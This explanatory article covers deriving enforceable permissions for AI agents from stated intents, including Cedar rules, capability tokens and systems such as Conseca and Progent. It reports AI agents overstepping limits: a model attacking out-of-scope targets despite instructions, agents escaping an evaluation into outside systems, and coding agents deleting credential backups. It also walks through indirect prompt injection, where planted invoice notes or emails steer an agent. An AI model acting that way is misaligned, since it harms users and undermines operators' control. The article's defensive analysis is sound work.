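# Derived directives for AI agents: rule sets, capability tokens and authorization grants

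## What counts as a derived directive

A derived directive is a machine-checkable permission that a system generates from an *intent*. An intent states the outcome somebody wants and its limits, but not the steps for reaching it. Software outside an AI model uses the directive to decide whether an action the model proposes may run.

Suppose a finance manager tells an AI agent, "Reconcile the third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500." The agent has to read the quarter's invoices, compare them with the ledger and write some small correcting entries. But the login it received when the company connected it to the accounting system also lets it pay suppliers, change their bank details, open the payroll and post entries of any size. The manager's instruction permits almost none of this, but the accounting system never receives the instruction and checks only that the login is valid.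 A derived directive restates the instruction in a form that the accounting system, or a checkpoint in front of it, can apply to each call.

### The agent and what it reads

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far, and it outputs a tool call, such as `post_adjustment` with an invoice number and an amount. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the call for the model with whatever credentials the harness holds and returns the result as text. The loop repeats until the task ends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) summarizes the process in three steps: the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. A check can be placed between the proposal and its execution. The review also distinguishes competence from permission, since a weak model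 can hold broad credentials and a model that reasons well may have no authority to act.

Tool results arrive in the same stream of text as the manager's request, and language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues noted in *AgentDojo* (2024). In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, to redirect its actions. For example, the notes field of a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction to change that supplier's account number before reconciling anything. If the model follows it, the harness makes the change with the company's login, which lets the attacker alter records in an accounting system they never had access to.

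Researchers often measure the problem with AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts with attackers' goals hidden in the data. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. After each run, fixed code checks the accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The benchmark uses code for this because the same injection might fool a second language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent did the attacker's task. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo.

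Agents also overstep with no attacker present. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", and released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use, while trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A limit that works only while the model respects it gives no protection against a hijacked agent and little against an agent that oversteps while pursuing its assigned task.

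### The confused deputy

The invoice agent's login gives it *ambient authority*, which is permission that applies to whatever a program names, without the program presenting a permission for that particular act. If the agent names the payroll file, the login lets it open the file. Programmers encountered the resulting security failure decades before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account, describes a case involving a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

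The compiler was in a directory named SYSX and collected statistics on which language features people used. The staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could save its statistics file there. The billing records were also in SYSX. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

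Hardy argued that nobody could reasonably blame the code that wrote the output. That code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence. The compiler then had two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who had started it, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. One possible fix, a check on file names inside the compiler, would have blocked people with good reason to write into SYSX, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. The staff added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen logical operators.

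His remedy was the *capability*, a single object that both identifies a resource and grants permission to act on it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already defined it as an "unforgeable ticket" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

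The invoice agent has the same problem as the compiler. It acts partly on the manager's request and partly on a login that predates the request, and the harness attaches that login to every call, regardless of whose words prompted it. The agent is also more exposed, because any sentence in any invoice might influence its choice of target, whereas an outsider could influence the compiler's choice only through the file name.

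### The reference monitor

A permission for the particular act is of little use unless something checks it. The standard account of what such a checker must be like is older still, from a study for the United States Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate access to a shared machine, so that a barrier around the machine was no help. His panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of authorized accesses. It has to meet three conditions:

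- Nobody can tamper with it. A monitor that an attacker can alter gives no assurance about anything.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

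Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that confinement for most of the supervisor program, which did essential work for users. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

A language model told to police its own tool calls is less reliable than a separate component. Text the model reads can change its behaviour, which amounts to tampering, and no one can test it on every input. Designers therefore give the job to separate components. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request, and a *policy enforcement point*, which sits on the path of the action, enforces the decision. A single program may do both. Suppose the invoice agent proposes an adjustment of $740.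 The enforcement point, perhaps a gateway in front of the accounting system, holds the call and sends its details to the decision point. The decision point finds that $740 is over the limit and denies the request. The gateway then drops the call, so it never reaches the *execution endpoint*, the service that would have made the entry.

That example assumes that the decision point has the $500 figure, which Anderson's list would not include. His monitor limits a program to the accesses that an external authority has approved for the program's user. The finance manager may well be entitled to post entries of $40,000, and a monitor that used her permissions would then let her agent post them too. The invoice task needs a list narrower than the manager's own rights, and a person or a system has to write that list specifically for the task.

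### The definition and its three artifacts

In *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a derived directive as "an executable or enforceable artifact generated from an intent through translation". Their three examples are an allowed rule set, a capability token and an authorization grant.

The document, draft-jiang-intent-security-03, has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. All four authors work at Huawei. The draft is dated 22 June 2026 and expires on 24 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. Its intended status is informational, and it specifies no protocol or message format. The IETF's tracker lists it as an individual draft, which means no IETF working group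 has adopted it. It provides vocabulary and an analysis of how directives go wrong as they pass between agents. The artifacts it groups together have separate histories.

An *allowed rule set* is a set of rules that a decision point evaluates at each call to decide which actions, arguments and contexts to permit. For the invoices, it might permit only reading third-quarter records and posting adjustments below $500. A *capability token* is an unforgeable, usually signed, capability that its holder presents with a request. The agent would carry one for small adjustments to those invoices but none for the payroll. An *authorization grant* is a record or credential of a principal's approval, and a server issues access tokens based on it. The *principal* here is the manager, whose authority the agent exercises.

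Rule sets, capability tokens and authorization grants can work together. A grant may lead to a token, and a rule set may govern what the token permits on a particular call.

### Borderline cases

Many things that restrict or guide agents resemble derived directives. The definition sets two conditions for telling them apart. The artifact must be translated from the intent, and it must be "executable or enforceable". The second condition is loosely worded, because a script of tool calls that a model writes from the manager's sentence is executable but restrains nothing. A checker can test a proposed action against any of the draft's three examples, so the sensible reading is that something other than the model must be able to enforce the artifact. The five common cases below are classified on that reading.

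| Artifact | Derived from this intent? | Enforced outside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rule, "never delete files" | Usually not | No |
| Standing API key | No | Yes, but only the key's own limits |
| Broad OAuth token | No, from a wider approval | Yes, but only the token's own scope |
| The agent's own plan | Yes | No |
| Approved plan in a signed token | Yes | Yes, if the endpoint checks every call |

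A system prompt is standing text that a developer places before the conversation, and a rule in it works only through the model's reading of it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity tests on GPT-6 Astra with instructions that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment. In some runs the model attacked unlisted simulated targets anyway, as Eastern Eye reported in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. At times it reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it. The tests show that a clearly worded limit can fail, but they cannot give a rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation.

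Moving the rule to a file server that refuses delete calls would enforce it, but the rule would still not come from the invoice task. A ban on deleting files is general policy that existed before the task and will probably remain after it. In the reference model of Jiang and colleagues, such policy comes from a separate policy authority, and the system checks whatever it derives from an intent against that policy. A standing rule can therefore affect a derived directive without being one.

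An API key is a secret string that a service uses to recognize a program. The service checks the key and rejects calls it doesn't cover, but the limits are whatever an administrator thought reasonable when issuing it, perhaps two years before anyone mentioned third-quarter invoices. Hardy's compiler had the same sort of licence. If a system issued a new key for this one task, valid only for small adjustments to the relevant invoices, that key would be a capability token even if it were called an API key.

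The broad OAuth token is the easiest of these to mistake for a derived directive. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on an account at another service without giving the application a password. The manager sees a screen saying that the agent wants to read and write accounting data, and she clicks "allow". The accounting service then issues a token with that scope and rejects calls that exceed it. The token resembles a derived directive because a principal approved it and a service outside the model enforces it. But she approved the application's ongoing access to her account. Neither the quarter nor the $500 is in the token, and an entry for $40,000 is within its scope. The problem is that this approval is too broad, since OAuth can also express a narrow one.

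The agent's own plan has the opposite problem to the OAuth token. It follows the manager's words far more closely, but nothing enforces it. Asked to plan before acting, the agent might write that it will list the third-quarter invoices, match them to the ledger, post corrections below $500 and report the rest. The model can abandon this plan on the next turn, after reading a poisoned invoice, and the harness will run the new call as readily as the old one. The plan has some use as evidence. Jiang and colleagues use *drift* to mean a divergence between the intent, with its limits, and what the agents plan or do. A reviewer can compare the written plan with the log, but by then the entries are already in the ledger.

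Now suppose the manager reads the same plan and approves it, and a service outside the model puts the steps, with their limits on amounts and dates, into a signed token. Any later change to the steps invalidates the signature. The accounting system verifies the token and compares each call with the approved steps, so a $740 adjustment fails even if the model has concluded that the adjustment is justified. The text may be identical to the plan in the previous case, but the accounting system now enforces it.

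The token limits the agent only if the accounting system refuses calls that arrive without one. Jiang and colleagues warn that agents can bypass a gateway through side paths, such as tool servers they can reach directly, so the draft also calls for the endpoint to enforce the limits. They also point out that the receiving system sometimes does not require human approval and leaves the agent to request it, in which case the agent can proceed without asking. A signature also does not guarantee that the directive matches the original intent. If the plan dropped the $500 limit and the manager did not notice, the accounting system will accept larger entries as long as they are validly signed. It may have no way to detect the omission because, as Jiang and colleagues observe, the original meaning of an intent may no longer be recoverable from the directive alone.

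## Turning a stated intent into checkable authority

A human assistant can act on "Handle my travel", but the instruction gives a policy decision point nothing to check. It sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the assistant may cancel an existing booking or send a passport number to a hotel. A person would fill these gaps from habit or ask, but a decision point cannot allow or deny a call until each one is settled, so someone or something has to add limits that the traveller never stated.

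The invoice instruction is more helpful because it specifies a quarter and an amount, but it has gaps too. "Under $500" could apply to each adjustment or to their total. It is also unclear whether reconciling the invoices includes emailing a supplier about a discrepancy.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to infer them from context. In the paper's opening example, a user asks four coding agents to tidy a directory that holds two trash files, two project files and `.env.old`, a backup of credentials. The agents should have deleted only the trash, but three of the four also deleted the credentials, with no attacker involved.

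Even a carefully worded intent does not always determine which permissions an agent should get. The usual aim is *least privilege*, which means giving the agent the smallest set of permissions that is enough for the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that there may be several such sets and no standard rule for choosing among them. For example, an agent that has to tell a supplier about a correction could either send email from the manager's account or comment in the supplier portal, and neither permission includes the other. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

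### Four ways to derive authority

| Method | Who supplies the input | What is deterministic | What a reviewer can re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a template | A person writes it beforehand; the requester picks it and fills in the blanks | Filling in the template | The template, the choice and the values |
| Narrowing a proposal | The agent's software proposes permissions; an administrator writes the policy | The narrowing, for a given policy version | The whole derivation, by running it again |
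| Generating rules | The requester writes the task; a developer chooses the context | Only the enforcement of the finished rules | The finished rules and the recorded inputs |
| Deciding at each call | The requester writes the task; the agent proposes the action | Nothing, if a model decides | The log of past decisions |

With a template, a person writes most of the rules in advance. An accounts department might write one for reconciliations that permits reading one quarter's invoices and posting adjustments up to a ceiling. The manager picks it and enters the quarter and the $500. Software fills in the blanks the same way every time, and the department can test the template before anyone uses it. However, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that rule writers cannot foresee every context, so fixed rules are too strict in some and too loose in others.

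Narrowing starts from a concrete list of permissions and cuts it down. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, an individual Internet-Draft, describes how an OAuth server could do this. The agent's software submits a structured description of the task, with a goal, the systems it needs, any constraints and an expiry date. It may add a list of the permissions it proposes to use. The server treats all of this as untrusted and applies the organization's policy to it. If the software has proposed a list, every permission *A* that the server derives must fit inside some proposed permission *B*:

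- *A* covers no resource outside *B*.
- Every action in *A* falls within an action in *B*.
- Every constraint in *B* also appears in *A*, with a value that is no looser.

The last condition catches a dropped limit. If *B* has a $500 ceiling and *A* has none, the server must treat the missing ceiling as the broadest possible value, so *A* fails the check.

McGuinness requires this kind of derivation to be reproducible. At a given server, the same task description and policy version must produce the same permissions, so an auditor can rerun the derivation and investigate any difference. Servers at two companies may still produce different permissions because each applies its own policy, and the draft treats that as intended.

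A reproducible result can still be wrong. If the agent proposes entries of up to $40,000 and the policy lets the manager's agents post that much, the server will derive the same excessive permission on every run. Agents tend to seek more access than they need. According to the summary of the ToolPrivBench benchmark in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, especially after a temporary failure.

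In generation, a model writes the permissions from the text of the request. McGuinness accepts that determinism is "not achievable" here, and instead asks the server to disclose that it uses generation and to record its inputs and policy version for later review. The draft advises reserving generation for cases where different vendors do not need to agree on the result. Once the rules are written, a reviewer can read them and a decision point can apply them identically to every call. But rerunning the model is a weak check, because a different answer does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong the first time.

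The remaining option is to write no rules in advance and judge each call as the agent proposes it. The judge, a person or another model, sees the actual invoice and amount. A model that also reads the notes on the invoice may be influenced by the same text that hijacked the agent, but without them it may lack the facts it needs to judge better than a fixed rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model review 18 scripted actions one at a time. It allowed 8 and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. The script contained no planted instructions, so the test shows only that a model can recognize overreach when nobody is trying to deceive it.

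### Bounding a task whose objects are unknown

When the manager gives the instruction, nobody may know which invoices need correcting, so the directive cannot list them. For such tasks McGuinness recommends *invariants*, conditions that must hold for every object the agent touches, whichever objects those turn out to be. The draft's examples include the customer who owns the record, an amount ceiling, a period of validity and read-only access apart from named write actions. If the invoice task concerned a single customer *c*, the rules for an invoice *i* and an adjustment of amount *a* might be:

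- The agent may read *i* if customer(*i*) = *c* and 1 July ≤ issued(*i*) ≤ 30 September.
- The agent may post *a* against *i* if it may read *i* and *a* < $500.

When the agent asks for an invoice, the decision point looks up its customer and issue date, then applies the rule. Those facts have to come from records that neither the agent nor an outsider can alter. If suppliers enter the issue date themselves, they can decide whether an invoice falls within the quarter.

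Choosing the invariants takes care, as the draft's example shows. McGuinness uses the invoice instruction almost word for word and derives two permissions from it, one to read invoices issued in the quarter and one to write journal entries of at most $500. The write permission has no date and no link to an invoice. The requirement that each adjustment refer to a source invoice appears only among the task's success criteria, and the draft forbids servers to derive authority from those. An agent with these permissions could post a $400 entry unrelated to any invoice, and could keep posting such entries because the draft defines no cumulative limit. The maximum also seems to allow an entry of exactly $500, which the manager's instruction excludes. The example is only illustrative, but a specialist wrote it for a task with unusually clear limits.

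### Fixing authority before the agent reads untrusted content

The case for deriving authority early rests on three premises:

1. Whatever derives the directive receives only trusted input.
2. The system freezes the directive before the agent reads anything untrusted.
3. The agent's model cannot change the directive.

If all three hold and every call passes through the check, text planted in an invoice cannot widen the agent's permissions, but it may still lead the agent to misuse the ones it already has.

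Tsai and Bagdasarian, of Google, put this argument into practice in a system called Conseca. When a user submits a task, a language model receives the request, the documentation for the available tools, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. It then writes a policy that states, for each kind of tool call, whether the agent may make the call, a pattern the arguments must match and a reason in plain English. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy barred deletion and allowed sending only from the user's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. A separate model plans the task and reads emails and files freely, while ordinary code checks each command it proposes against the finished policy. If the code refuses a command, it returns the reason and the agent may try something else.

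Conseca's developers tested a prototype on 20 email and file tasks of their own, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks with no policy, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that barred all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails, whereas Conseca blocked the forwarding on every task except one. Conseca was about as useful as the looser fixed policy and gave more protection, but 20 tasks and one planted email are a small test, and the developers call the results preliminary.

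Whether the input is trustworthy depends on what the developer lets the policy-writing model read. The Conseca prototype trusts file and directory names. But the sender of an attachment that the user saves may have chosen its name, and a name can be long enough to contain an instruction to the model. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this danger for email addresses, but they planted their instruction in the body of an email, which the policy-writing model never reads. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, describe the same weakness in dataspaces, where organizations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. An agent that drafts a policy for a database has to look at its column names and sample values, and an attacker may have written some of them. Hiding such names from the model would remove the weakness but make the policy less precise. A model that can see the company's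 email addresses can restrict messages to the user's own team, but without them it might have to allow messages to the whole company.

A trusted person may also quote an untrusted one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive permissions only from the authenticated user's message and exclude attachments, web pages, tool output and the agent's memory. But if the manager pastes a supplier's email into her message and adds "please sort this out", the supplier's words become part of the message that determines the permissions. An agent that has already read an invoice containing malicious instructions might also write the task description that McGuinness's server receives. In both designs, the organization's standing policy still limits the permissions granted, but the stated intent no longer comes only from a trusted source.

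Freezing the directive is hardest when the agent discovers midway what the task requires. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy generator has no access to the email, so it must predict what the tasks will need. Conseca allowed the planted email to succeed in only one case, where the user had similarly asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The policy stayed frozen, but it was already broad enough to allow the attack.

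One alternative is to settle the details before asking for permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which authorizes only the operations that the text of a task implies. The agent should first replace indirect references, such as "the amount on the bill", with actual values to avoid interrupting the user later. The paper's benchmark pairs vague tasks with refined versions, and PAuth is supposed to block the calls in the vague versions. Zhu and Wang instead split the task. An agent looking for duplicate records gets read-only permission, and can delete one named record only after the user has selected it. McGuinness requires a new approval for any broadening of permissions. These methods stop planted text from widening the permissions directly. However, the user's decision now depends on information such as the amount on the bill or the list of duplicates, which may contain an attacker's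 text.

It is fairly easy to stop an agent from editing a directive's text, since another program can hold it, but a rule's effect also depends on what the rule refers to. If a rule permits reading everything in a folder called "Q3 invoices", an agent that can move files can widen its own access without changing the rule. Lee and Lee tested this with 90 edits to a sample agreement, checking each against 344,512 requests. Six of the edits changed only the sensitivity classification of a data field, not the policy text. All six changed what the agreement authorized, but a tool that compared the old and new policy text passed all of them. Lee and Lee propose treating a change of classification as a change of policy, which would send all six edits to a human reviewer but requires a registry they have not yet built.

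*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections to Conseca. The first is that a hijacked planner could predict the policy and reach the attacker's goal through a series of individually permitted steps. This does not refute the argument for early fixing, which concerns only how broad the permissions are. The second is that Conseca assumes its policy generator is safe. Early fixing keeps attackers from widening a directive after it is written, but it doesn't help if the directive was too broad from the start.

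### How often generated directives are wrong

The rule in Conseca's published example is looser than the explanation beside it. According to the explanation, the recipient of an urgent reply must be on the user's list of work contacts, but the rule's pattern accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including `ali@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that explanations and rules match.

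Zhu and Wang measured how well models draft limits on an agent's actions. Their gateway turns the user's message into a short-lived *intent certificate*. The certificate lists the permitted classes of action, such as read, create or delete, along with limits on the records and effects, a confidence level and an expiry time. The gateway hides tools that the certificate does not cover, then allows each call only if both the certificate and the organization's standing policy permit it. A faulty certificate therefore cannot let the agent exceed the standing policy, but it can let the agent do things the user did not ask for.

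In a scripted test of 176 cases, using certificates supplied by the researchers, the gateway exposed no unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no call that exceeded the request. Three open-weight models were much less reliable at writing certificates. Given 55 requests each, they identified the class of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but the exact limits on resources in only 18% to 58%. For example, they often correctly identified a request to create something but got the location or amount wrong.

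These mistakes also appeared in complete runs. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that exceeded the request. In 24 of them, the agent had increased an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. The gateway held all 40 for review, so none took effect. This is weak evidence of safety because the gateway also completed none of 108 harmless trials outright. It produced a draft for review in 36 of those, and most of the others failed because the agent's calls were malformed. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the same runs, stricter checks on the limits removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 harmless ones. They wrote the tasks themselves and did not test the strongest models available, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems.

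Models lose similar details when they write policies for conventional software. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written rules into Rego, a policy language, in a single attempt, as a baseline for a more elaborate method. The model got 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something wrong. It left out conditions about who owned a record 60% of the time and conditions about a record's status 44% of the time. A rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about any nurse. The same kind of error would turn permission to adjust third-quarter invoices into permission to adjust any invoice.

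Automatic syntax checks do not catch a policy that is valid but allows or denies the wrong requests. *Reparo* (2026) reports that 99% to 100% of its generated policies were valid after a repair step, where "valid" means that the policy language's own checker accepts them. The paper measures separately whether the policies' decisions are correct. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a typical error, a policy that allows access to "project-\*" when the requirement was "project-data/\*". A syntax checker would accept either version, but the broader one would also allow access to a folder called "project-salaries".

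Examples of correct decisions seem to help a great deal. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model proposed rules from a log of past access decisions instead of a written request. Across ten runs, the rules' rate of wrongly granting access in held-out cases never exceeded 0.8%. In one run the model missed a rule because a broader one fitted the same 54 approvals, and nothing in the log distinguished the two. A one-off instruction to an agent usually has no such log.

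Generated directives can also be too narrow. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites research in which frontier models withheld access a task needed and granted access it did not need. Some of Conseca's failures came from overly narrow directives. It refused to let the agent create an empty summary file because the task did not strictly require that step, and the agent could not find another way to proceed.

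### How well people review them

A person can review and approve a directive before the agent starts. McGuinness requires this approval, while Conseca's design leaves it to the developer. Neither source tests whether the approver would notice a missing limit. The closest evidence is Yan's study, in which people wrote rules themselves or decided on individual actions.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another ruled only on the actions that a model referred to them. The rest set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

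People who set rules blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for those who decided everything themselves and 54% for those who had a model screening for them. The difference between the rules group and the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most rules left the decision to the user. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in the rules group, users had approved 133 when prompted. In the model-screened group, the model referred all seven excess actions to users, who approved 46% of those referrals.

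Yan's figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because no real accounts were at stake and some of the excess actions were fairly harmless. Nearly everyone approved phoning the airport to confirm a flight, for example. But in the rules group, 17 of the 23 people asked let the agent read private messages the task did not require. If people so readily approve a single action described in plain language, there is little reason to expect them to spot a missing condition in a page of generated rules.

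Organizations can reserve human review for changes that broaden access, but they then need a filter that recognizes those changes. Lee and Lee applied one set of filtering conditions to 69 edits that changed both the text and the effect of a policy. The conditions let 33 of the edits through without review when read literally, and none when read as covering any relaxation of the policy. The stricter reading means more work for reviewers. At the rate of review Lee and Lee measured, a central pool would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants in the dataspace. That estimate is for data-sharing agreements, and agents that need a new directive for every task would presumably generate far more requests for approval.

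## Allowed rule sets

An allowed rule set works like a function that takes a proposed call and returns one of three answers:

`decide(agent, tool, arguments, context) → allow | deny | ask`

The context covers facts that the call does not contain, such as the time of day or an invoice's issue date in the ledger. "Ask" means that the enforcement point holds the call until a person approves or refuses it. No language model takes part in this step, even if a model wrote the rules.

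The rules are stored at the policy decision point, so the agent doesn't have to hold and present them as it would a capability token. An administrator can therefore tighten a rule mid-task, and the change applies to the agent's next call. But the decision point has to identify the caller, because the agent's identity determines which rules apply. If an invoice agent also runs a payroll task under the same identity, each task gets the other's permissions unless the rules distinguish between the tasks.

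### How rules combine

A rule set needs a default for calls that no rule covers and a way to resolve conflicts between rules. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, denies calls by default and has both `permit` and `forbid` rules, as Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. It allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does.

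With default denial, an author who forgets a `permit` rule blocks useful work but exposes nothing. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, several people can write rules without coordinating. For example, the finance department can forbid changes to audited invoices, and no permission that a system generates for a single task can override that. Wu and colleagues include a similar restriction in EBL-Core, their proposed specification for checking high-risk actions. Its operational policy can add requirements to the organization's root policy but cannot remove or weaken any.

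Some permissions come with an *obligation*, something that has to happen before or alongside the action. XACML, an older standard for access rules, lets a decision point attach obligations to its answer, such as writing a log entry. In EBL-Core, an obligation requires evidence, such as a record of the manager's approval. The decision point allows the action only if it has valid evidence for every obligation, so a missing or expired approval blocks the action.

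### The invoice task in Cedar

The manager's instruction needs two permissions. The third rule below is a standing prohibition from the finance department.

```
// 1. Read third-quarter invoices
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"read_invoice",
  resource is Invoice
) when {
  resource.issued >= 20260701 && resource.issued <= 20260930
};

// 2. Post small adjustments to them
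permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"post_adjustment",
  resource is Invoice
) when {
  resource.issued >= 20260701 && resource.issued <= 20260930 &&
  context.cents > -50000 && context.cents < 50000
};

// 3. Nobody may adjust a locked invoice
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"post_adjustment",
  resource is Invoice
) when { resource.locked };
```

The rules use cents for money and whole numbers for dates so that Cedar can compare them directly. Rule 2 has a lower limit because an adjustment can be negative. Without that limit, an entry of −$40,000 would pass, since it is less than $500.

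When the agent proposes a call, the enforcement point sends Cedar the agent's identity, the action, the ledger's record of the invoice and the amount. Four calls, all on unlocked invoices, show how the rules work:

- **Read an invoice issued on 14 August.** Rule 1 matches the agent, the action and the date. Rules 2 and 3 concern adjustments, so they do not apply. Cedar finds one `permit` and no `forbid`, and allows the call.
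- **Read an invoice issued on 20 May.** Rule 1 fails on the date, and no other rule covers reading. Nothing forbids the call, but nothing permits it either, so Cedar denies it.
- **Post $480 to the August invoice.** The date is in range and 48,000 cents is within the limits, so rule 2 matches. Rule 3 does not match because the invoice is unlocked. Cedar allows the call.
- **Post $520 to the August invoice.** The date is in range but 52,000 cents is too much, so rule 2 fails. No other rule permits adjustments, and Cedar denies the call.

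If an auditor then locked the August invoice, rule 2 would still match a $480 adjustment. Rule 3 would match it too, and Cedar would deny the call.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the application needs its own step to refer the $520 adjustment to the manager. For example, a fourth rule could permit larger adjustments when `context.approved` is true. The enforcement point would ask the manager, set that value if she agreed and submit the call again. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, can return "ask" directly because its decisions can take any structure. But a Rego policy has to define the default denial and the precedence of prohibitions, which Cedar has built in.

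### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language designed for agents' tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions and specifies a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, measure a list's length or match text against a pattern. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

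The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return an error message. By default, Progent returns the reason and lets the agent try something else, as Conseca does. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) takes a harsher approach for agents that manage mobile networks, ending the agent's session after a single unauthorized query. This stops a hijacked agent sooner but also stops one that has made an innocent mistake.

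Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the call. If `post_adjustment` takes an invoice number and an amount, a rule can enforce the $500 limit but cannot look up the issue date. To allow only third-quarter invoices, the rule would have to list their numbers, and Progent may have to add them after the agent has found the invoices.

As in Conseca, a language model writes the first rules before the agent has read anything untrusted. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need changing. It sees the call at this stage but not the result. If it decides that they might, it reads the result and proposes a new version. Text planted in the result could influence that proposal, so a separate program compares the new rules with the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P′* is the proposed policy, then:

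- If *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically.
- Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and numerical conditions. Here it searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* blocks. If the model has changed `amount < 500` to `amount <= 500`, the solver finds 500 and Progent treats the change as an expansion. If the solver proves that no such call exists, the change is safe to apply in the sense that it adds no permissions. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow between approvals.

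In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permissions to read email, look up the account and send Slack messages. This is an expansion, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. The agent then reads an email with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose a permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

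Narrowing a rule can still help an attacker. Before the agent looked up the account name, the approved rules allowed Slack messages to anyone. If planted text had caused the model to narrow the rule to the attacker's account, the change would have passed the check, because the old rule already allowed those messages.

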